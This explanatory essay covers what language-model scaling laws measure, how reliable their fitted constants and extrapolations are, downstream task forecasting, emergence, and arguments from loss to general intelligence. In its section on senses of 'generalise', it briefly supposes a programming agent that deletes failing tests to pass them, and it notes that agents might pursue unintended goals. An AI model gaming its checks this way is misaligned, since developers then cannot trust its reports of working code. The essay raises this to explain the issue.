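# What scaling laws can tell us about general intelligence and agency

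## What a scaling law says and what the question asks

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fit a curve to their final errors. For language models, error falls smoothly as computing power grows over many orders of magnitude, and developers use small runs to decide how large a model to build and how long to train it. Many people have also read the curves as evidence that training larger models in the same way will produce general intelligence, or systems that pursue goals effectively. Whether the curves support that reading depends first on what they measure.

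### Prediction, loss and compute

A language model's only task in the main phase of its training is to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. After "she locked the door and put the key in her", a good model gives most of the probability to words like "pocket" or "bag" and almost none to "although". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. A large model has billions of parameters, and the procedure repeats this adjustment over billions or trillions of tokens.

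The loss is the model's average error at this task. The error on each token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, without the minus sign, and is measured in nats. It is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

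Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

### The formula

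Most work on language models now uses a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even an ideal predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The second term is the loss added by finite size, since even the best possible model with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added by finite training, since a model that has seen only D tokens predicts less well than the best model of its size. The last two terms together make up the excess loss, which is the part that more resources can remove.

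The loss can always be split into these three parts. The empirical assumptions are that the second part depends only on N, that the third depends only on D, and that each follows a power law. Under a power law, multiplying N by ten shrinks the second part by the same factor whatever the starting value of N.

In the published fit, E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, and the exponents a and b are 0.34 and 0.28. Chinchilla, which the team built to test its conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4 divided by (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token. Making the model and the data each ten times larger multiplies compute by a hundred, from about 5.9 × 10^23 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The size term drops to 0.038, the data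 term to 0.086, and the predicted loss to 1.81.

The total loss has fallen by only 6%, but the excess loss has halved. The smaller model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. For the larger model the number is 6.1, and the floor is 5.4. These figures don't show whether the larger model can prove a theorem or book a flight.

The formula also determines how fast loss falls with compute when developers divide it optimally between model size and training tokens. For a given amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so the lowest loss comes from a split between the extremes. The best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting these values into the formula makes both terms shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the published exponents, that power is about −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly 30%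 of the remaining excess loss.

The constants are less precise than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. The exponents in the main text were rounded too coarsely, and the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. The refit raises E to 1.82, which also changes the worked example.

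| Constants from | Parameters, tokens | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

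The two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla. At a hundred times the compute, their predictions differ by 0.07 nats, which is more than half of the improvement that either fit predicts. The first fit implies that loss could fall at most 0.25 nats below Chinchilla's, and the second implies at most 0.16.

### How firm the curve is

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published the first influential scaling laws for language models. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that developers should use extra compute mainly to train larger models. With ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and data should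 grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla this way, and it outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model with four times the parameters trained with about the same compute. They suspected that the earlier study had erred in how it lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) over a training run.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with over 900 training runs and found that the learning-rate decay Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. They first reproduced the earlier result, with the best model size growing roughly as the 0.85 power of compute. Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser separately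 for each model size lowered it to about 0.5, the later study's figure.

So the disagreement came largely from how small models were handled. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Small-Scale Experiments*, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations at each scale, but with 256 the law was accurate. A scaling law describes what well-tuned training achieves, so runs that aren't tuned carefully can hide it.

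The form of the curve is also open to dispute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws with no irreducible term, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving the term out changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models in the Pythia series. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a hybrid of the two studies' formulas usually predicts held-out runs better than the formula given above. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes the latter as well supported but lists several alternatives. It adds that at a large enough scale E is much larger than the other terms, and the choice between training configurations stops mattering.

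The choice of curve makes little difference within the range of the data, but the errors grow outside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula fitted a full set of runs well, including the largest, but that its predictions of large runs from small ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other values of the constants that fitted four published sets of runs at least as well as the values from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the optimum still differed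 by a factor of about 75. It is well established that loss falls smoothly with scale, but its exact level at a hundred or a thousand times the scale of existing runs is much less certain.

### Scaling laws and historical trends

Public discussion often confuses scaling laws with historical trends. A scaling law comes from controlled training runs, in which researchers vary the model size and the data and keep the rest of the method as constant as they can. A historical trend plots the performance of released models against their release dates. Between releases, developers may change the size, the data, the architecture, the training method and the amount of computation the model uses when it answers, so the trend combines the effects of all these changes.

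*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability over time and found that progress had sped up on three of them. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to produce reasoning tokens and used more computation when answering. A curve over time cannot separate the effects of these changes. The Hoffmann formula could not have predicted the acceleration either, because it has no term for any of them.

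*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression to break down the historical trend in MMLU-Pro scores across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the regression separates the effect of training compute from those of the release period, the developer and the individual model. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than the small developers who served as the baseline.

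At the frontier, the top model's compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation. These estimates are observational, so some of the effect attributed to compute may come from things that tend to accompany it, such as better data or more skilled staff. The sample also ends soon after reasoning models appeared. Even so, the study supports the claims that scale has driven much of the progress at the frontier and that the trend over time is steeper than scale alone would make it.

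Data from longer periods also support this. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023, estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Better methods therefore keep moving the curve that a scaling law describes. If methods improved fast enough, a historical trend could continue after compute stopped growing. It could also stall because nobody paid for larger training runs, even if every scaling law still held.

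### Three senses of "generalise"

Researchers care whether a model generalises, because one that merely memorised its training text would be of little use. "Generalise" can mean at least three things.

In the narrowest sense, a model generalises if it does well on new samples of the same kind of data, as when it trains on some web pages and predicts others from the same collection. In a broader sense, it generalises if it can do kinds of task that its training did not cover, as a person who has learned chess might quickly pick up an unfamiliar game. In a third sense, which applies to agents (systems that take actions toward some end), it generalises if it keeps pursuing the same goal in situations unlike those of its training. Suppose developers train a programming agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and the only way to pass during training is to repair the program.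 If the agent later gets permission to edit the tests too, it might still repair the program, or it might delete the tests that fail. Both behaviours are consistent with its training, and its programming skill would carry over in either case, but the goal would differ.

Scaling laws for loss describe the first of these. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens from the same collection of web pages as their training text and measured the loss on those. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss to estimate the loss on unseen text, without a separate test set. They could do this because they had more text than their models could use, so every prediction in training was on text new to the model. Both groups measured loss on text from the same source as the training text, so neither curve shows what happens when the task changes.

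Kaplan and colleagues took a step toward the second sense by also testing their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss on these texts was higher than on the original collection by a roughly constant amount, but the two fell together. This is evidence that improvement is not confined to one source of text. However, it only concerns predicting the next token of ordinary written language, and books and encyclopaedia articles are fairly similar to web pages. Finding out whether a model can carry out an unfamiliar kind of task requires a different test. The loss also can't show changes in the third sense, because the measurement involves no actions or goals.

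### The weak and strong hypotheses

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the case for scaling into two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that a model's loss on held-out data falls as a power law in training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that, as the loss falls, new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge. They regard the weak version as testable but uninteresting in itself, and the strong version as the one people care about, though unfalsifiable as it stands. (The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had earlier used the same labels for a different contrast. There the strong hypothesis is that simply enlarging a suitable network will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour, and the weak one that researchers must first find the right algorithms for each part of the mind and then scale those.)

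Both definitions need some adjustment. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest that the weak hypothesis would fail if the loss stopped falling. But the formula includes an irreducible term, E, so some flattening is expected, and only a flattening well above E would count against the law. Since E is itself an estimate, 1.69 on one fit and 1.82 on another, the two cases may be hard to tell apart near the floor. The weak hypothesis is best taken as a claim about excess loss, meaning the loss above E. The strong hypothesis need not involve surprise to bear on the larger question, because abilities that improved gradually and predictably as loss fell would support the hope (or the fear) of general intelligence from scale at least as well as sudden jumps would.

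Drawing conclusions about general intelligence or agency from a scaling law requires a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first inference, from compute to loss, is the weak hypothesis, and it is well supported within the range of past experiments.

The second runs from loss to performance on particular tasks. Loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. Gwern estimates that a model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the difference. A small change in the average can therefore accompany a large change in some ability, or no change at all. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

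The argument then has to get from good results on many tasks to general intelligence. That requires the results to reflect some common ability that would also show up on tasks nobody has thought to test, which is generalisation in the second sense. High scores on a hundred tests are weaker evidence of such an ability if developers trained their models with those tests in mind.

The inference to agency also starts from these task results. When researchers measure loss, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, so a bad prediction has no effect on the text that follows. An agent's steps change the situation it has to work in next, so it has to notice when a step has gone wrong and recover. An agent could be very competent at this and still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, so evidence that scale makes systems more competent doesn't show what they will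 use that competence for.

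## From lower loss to performance on particular tasks

A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run wants to know what the finished model will be able to do. Developers usually predict this in two steps. They extrapolate a scaling law from small runs to estimate the planned model's loss, then convert that loss into a score on some task, using a second curve fitted to the small models' test results. Researchers call the task "downstream" because the model is tested on it only after its training on prediction, and they call the resulting forecast a downstream scaling law.

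### Two curves in a row

The second curve needs a shape. One common choice is

score = a·exp(cL) + b

where L is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, treat this as the best case, because the score then lies on a straight line when plotted against exp(cL), and a straight line is easy to extend. Another common choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts at the score of random guessing, climbs, and levels off at a ceiling.

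An invented example shows how each step can go wrong. Suppose that scores on a test with four options per question follow the curve 0.25 + 0.65/(1 + exp(10(L − 2.0))), where L is the model's loss. A model with a loss of 2.4 scores 26%, barely above guessing. At 2.2 the score is 33%, at 2.0 it is 57.5%, and at 1.8 it is 82%. A researcher whose small models all had losses above 2.4 would see only noise around 25%, and couldn't work out the loss at which scores start to climb or how high they go.

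Errors in the first step also carry into the second. The two published fits of the Hoffmann formula predict losses of 1.81 and 1.89 for the same 700-billion-parameter model. On the invented curve, those losses correspond to scores of 82% and 74%, so the forecast is uncertain by eight percentage points even if that curve is exactly right.

Some teams skip the intermediate loss and fit accuracy directly against compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says this is often reliable under controlled conditions, but that downstream prediction in general is much noisier than predicting loss. Other teams keep the two steps but replace the average loss on web text with the loss on the task's own correct answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that this works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers,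 and leaves open whether the loss on those answers tracks the performance people care about.

Neither curve covers post-training. After pretraining (the main, predictive phase), developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. This can change task scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same. A forecast based only on pretraining runs therefore applies to a version of the model that few people will use.

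### How many tasks follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often the straight-line form fits. They reanalyzed results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024 for language models of different sizes, trained on several large text collections. The models were tested on 46 established tasks, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and parts of BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tests). For each task, the three researchers plotted the score against the loss and sorted the plot into one of six types.

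| Type of scaling | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but individual models scatter widely |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then climbs steeply, along an S-shaped curve |

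Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable.

Models can get worse at some tasks as they get better at predicting ordinary text, a pattern called inverse scaling. Suppose a task asks the model to finish a well-known proverb with some word other than the usual one. A model lowers its loss on ordinary text partly by giving the usual ending more probability, so better prediction pushes it toward the wrong answer. A still better model might learn to give more weight to the instruction, and its score would recover. The curve would then be U-shaped, and anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

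The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, and it depends on how close a fit must be to count as predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their claim to current practice, and think better measurement and fitting may remove some of the irregularity. Gadre and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion from their experiments. According to the summary in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they found that single tasks can be hard to predict, but an average over dozens of them follows a clearer trend. The two conclusions are compatible, since irregularities in separate tasks partly cancel in an average. A developer may be able to forecast the average score fairly well without knowing which tasks will improve.

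### The curve depends on how one measures

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers therefore have to choose a common validation set, a sample of text on which they measure every model's loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that this choice can reverse the result of the comparison.

They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. One task was HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. When loss was measured on C4, both groups lay on the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at HellaSwag for any given loss. A natural explanation is that they were worse at predicting code, which raised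 their measured loss without affecting their HellaSwag scores. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the models trained on RedPajama were ahead under one validation set and behind under the other, even though the models and their answers were the same.

Whether a task appears to follow a scaling law also depends on the details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appear in a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues (2025). Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss on C4 of 200 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from that project's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters, so that they could plot both projects' results on the same axes. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had a nonmonotonic curve in the first project and a clean scaling law in the second. The projects used different numbers of answer options for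 it, among other differences in prompts and model design. BoolQ appeared trendless in the second project only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was visible over the wider range in the first project.

The BoolQ case suggests that some of the irregular tasks among the 46 might also prove regular if someone tested a wider range of models. Other irregularities may be mistakes. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded one task, SocialIQA, because a version of the testing software used in the first project marked wrong answers as correct. None of this helps a forecaster much, because a curve that depends on the number of answer options or on the prompt must be rechecked in every new setting.

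### Emergence and the choice of metric

Breakthrough scaling has attracted more attention than the other types, mostly under the name "emergence". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody can therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

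In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the metrics researchers choose and needn't reflect any fundamental change in the larger models. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If the correct answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

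| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance of getting all ten right | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 181 |

A model that gets half the tokens right would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions, so it would look as if it had no ability at all. Yet its performance on single tokens is already far above chance, given a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Someone who tracked the accuracy per token would see a gradual improvement and could anticipate the later rise in whole answers. (Real errors are rarely independent, so the exact figures will differ. An agent that has to take many correct steps in a row faces a similar multiplication.)

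This argument is more about whether jumps in performance can be predicted than whether they matter. If the ten tokens are a telephone number, nine correct digits are useless, and the rise from 0.1% to 90% is what a user would notice. But if every jump were of this kind, researchers could forecast the jumps by using a metric that improves more smoothly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether smoother metrics remove the jumps. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks throughout training. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU and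 C-Eval, which are sets of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two examinations with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also began to rise only near the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better, did improve earlier. This is little evidence of ability, because a model can improve its score by becoming less confident, without knowing any answers. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. When loss was above the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75.

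These results count against the view that metrics explain every jump. They also suggest that loss describes emergence better than model size does, since models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss. A small model can reach that loss if it trains on enough data, which would explain why LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, could outperform GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply generally, because loss depends on the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and on the training text. Du and colleagues also warn that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

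There is a theoretical reason to expect some real jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem. At each level of difficulty, a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve it. Changing the metric doesn't enable a network with too few layers to solve the problem. But this is one artificial problem, and it's unclear how many ordinary tasks have a similar hard requirement.

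A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. A jump can persist as a split between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, with some runs acquiring the ability and others not. The average over many runs can then rise gradually with scale, even though each run either succeeds or fails. A developer who can afford only one large run could estimate the probability of getting the ability, but couldn't predict whether that run would succeed.

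Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Exact-match scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but some jumps remain under smoother metrics. This is a problem for forecasting because the two kinds can look the same beforehand, with small models scoring zero or no better than chance.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The ten-token argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to prefer one option to a few others. Scores on these tests are still hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve widely used benchmarks and traced the difficulty to how researchers calculate the scores.

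The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The next stage keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The question then counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability. At each stage, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the original probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, this was true of only about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further. The order of the metrics was the same in most of their comparisons, but not all.

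Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest equally among three others, each of those gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The correct answer has the same probability in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability would not determine the score.

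Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options typically rise together as compute grows, so scale doesn't reliably separate the right option from the wrong ones either. This makes sense if a better model first learns what kind of answer fits the question. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, it may give more probability to both "Canberra" and "Sydney" and less to words that aren't cities. If "Canberra" goes from 0.02 to 0.05 while "Sydney" goes from 0.01 to 0.08, the loss on the correct answer falls, but the model now ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra" and gets the question wrong.

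Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the score depends on which option has the highest probability on each question, and shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out as random measurement errors would. Continuous metrics don't remove it either. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it tracked compute no better than the rescaled probability did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they leave open whether this would work, because for a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

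### Equal loss and equal ability

The evidence so far concerns forecasts from smaller models to larger ones. Results are more encouraging on the separate question of whether two models with the same loss can do the same things.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined over 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines the relation between loss on general text and loss on tasks. By the loss on a task they mean the loss on the correct answer, given the question. They fitted curves of the form

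L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the two E terms are the irreducible losses on the text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Then they changed one part of the training at a time and looked for a change in the curve. Model size, the optimiser's settings and the amount of text the model could read at once made almost no difference. The tokenizer made little. Even the architecture mattered very little, although they compared transformers with Mamba, a model that processes text by a quite different mechanism. Only the training data moved the curve substantially.

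Their comparison of individual models shows how much the training data matters. The models below each have about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens from either C4 or FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational content.

| Model and training data | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average loss on five tasks |
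|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| Llama (a transformer), FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

All four models predict general text about equally well on average. Changing the architecture changes the task losses only slightly, but changing the data more than doubles the loss on MMLU's examination questions and slightly lowers the loss on HellaSwag. So models with equal loss on general text have roughly equal ability if they learned from the same data, but can differ greatly on some tasks if they didn't.

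Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on correct answers, which, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is predictable until later scoring steps make it less so. On ARC-Challenge, one of their Mamba models followed the curve smoothly although its accuracy never rose above chance. Loss may therefore reveal gradual progress beneath an apparent jump in accuracy, but it can also follow a smooth curve when a model has no usable ability. The result for accuracy itself rests more on Du and colleagues, who found that models of different sizes trained on the same data had the same scores at the same loss on all 12 of their tasks. They saw mostly the same pattern in published results for the LLaMA models, except early in the training of the largest one.

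There are exceptions to this rule. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a training method that grows a network by gradually adding layers to a smaller one, which markedly changes how loss translates into accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2023) that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Du and colleagues respond that Liu and colleagues' theory covers models that are close to their lowest possible loss and are then trained further on a specific task, whereas large language models generally stop well short of that point. The rule therefore seems to hold for ordinary pretraining, but may fail under unusual training methods or after further training.

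In the 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call this rule the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and base a research method on it. A researcher who wants to improve a model's design keeps the data fixed, finds the design that reaches any given loss with the least compute, and expects the abilities to follow from the loss. The experiments can be very small, because well-tuned models of 4 million parameters already follow the scaling law for loss and train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Training a model with a billion parameters once takes as much compute as 65,536 runs of that size. Tuning also gets easier with scale. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

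But good tuning doesn't make distant extrapolation safe. Even with well-tuned runs, Lourie and colleagues got very different estimates of the irreducible loss from independent samples, and so different forecasts. The same problem appeared when they compared two places to put normalisation, an operation that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Putting it before each main computation in a layer worked better at every scale where they trusted the curves. That ranking held at larger scales if they assumed both designs had the same irreducible loss, but if they let each design have its own, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the other design won. Small differences in the fit can therefore change which design looks better at untested scales.

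The correspondence also can't be used on its own to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached. Suppose two laboratories train different architectures on the same text and both models reach a loss of 1.9. If one passes a law examination, the correspondence is a good reason to expect that the other will too. But until someone trains a model to that loss and tests it, the correspondence gives no reason to expect either a pass or a failure. Even if the score is a function of the loss, as the correspondence implies for fixed data, that function may be flat, U-shaped or abrupt at losses that no model has reached. The correspondence is therefore not enough to support the strong scaling hypothesis, which claims that the abilities at lower losses will be new and valuable.

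### Forecasting from the first part of a run

If no single formula fits all tasks, a forecaster could instead learn the patterns from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to do this. The network takes a model's accuracy on a task at successive points in training, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text, and predicts a range of likely accuracies at a later point. They trained it on 144 runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks.

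The network used the first 20% of each new run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss. The network also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, and on models larger than any in its training data. Its uncertainty estimates were close to correct, with about 78% of the actual results falling within a range meant to contain 80%.

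Most of the improvement came from using the past accuracies without assuming a formula. Leaving out all information about loss lost only about a tenth of the gain. Supplying the average loss instead of the individual token probabilities was no better than supplying neither. This fits the suspicion that the average discards something useful. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts most tokens moderately well and the other predicts many very well and some very badly.

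Accuracy on many of these tasks doesn't change much over a run, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, always guessing the average from the training runs gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. A harder test is to pick which of two runs will finish with the higher score on a task. The network was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curves 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. All the tasks were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to writing a program or a proof.

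The method also requires the run to have started. It forecasts from 20% of a run to the end, a fivefold increase in training compute, using earlier test results from the same model. A laboratory planning a model with a hundred times the compute of its last one has no test results from the new model. If accuracy stays at chance through the first fifth of a run, past accuracies give no sign of a later climb, so any warning would have to come from the token probabilities, which contributed only a small part of the method's success.

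## The argument from falling loss to general intelligence

One argument that scaling can produce general intelligence tries to avoid relying on forecasts for single tasks, which are often unreliable. It holds that a model that predicted text well enough would need every intellectual ability that people use in writing it. If so, a model with a low enough loss must have all of these abilities, and nobody has to work out the loss at which each one appears. Faith in scale has had large practical effects. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for better architectures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have said that the discovery of scaling laws led them to build ever larger systems.

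*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the reasoning before attacking it. Slightly adapted, it goes like this:

1. Predicting text perfectly would require every intellectual ability.
2. A language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and training grow.
3. The level toward which the loss falls is low enough to require those abilities.
4. So a large enough model will be generally intelligent.

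People usually support the opening premise by claiming that answering questions as well as a person is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that could do it could also solve every other problem in AI. One can turn any question into a prediction problem by writing it down, adding the word "Answer" and asking for the words that follow. One commenter on the post doubts that language can express so much, and gives the example of describing a face to a painter who has never seen it. The post's author replies that one could dictate the picture as a grid of colours, but is not strongly committed to the premise.

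### Why the last improvements might matter most

Gwern gives the best-known defence of the argument by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. He measures the loss in bits per character, where guessing uniformly among the 256 possible values of a byte gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings the loss to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 its text can pass for human writing for a few sentences at a time.

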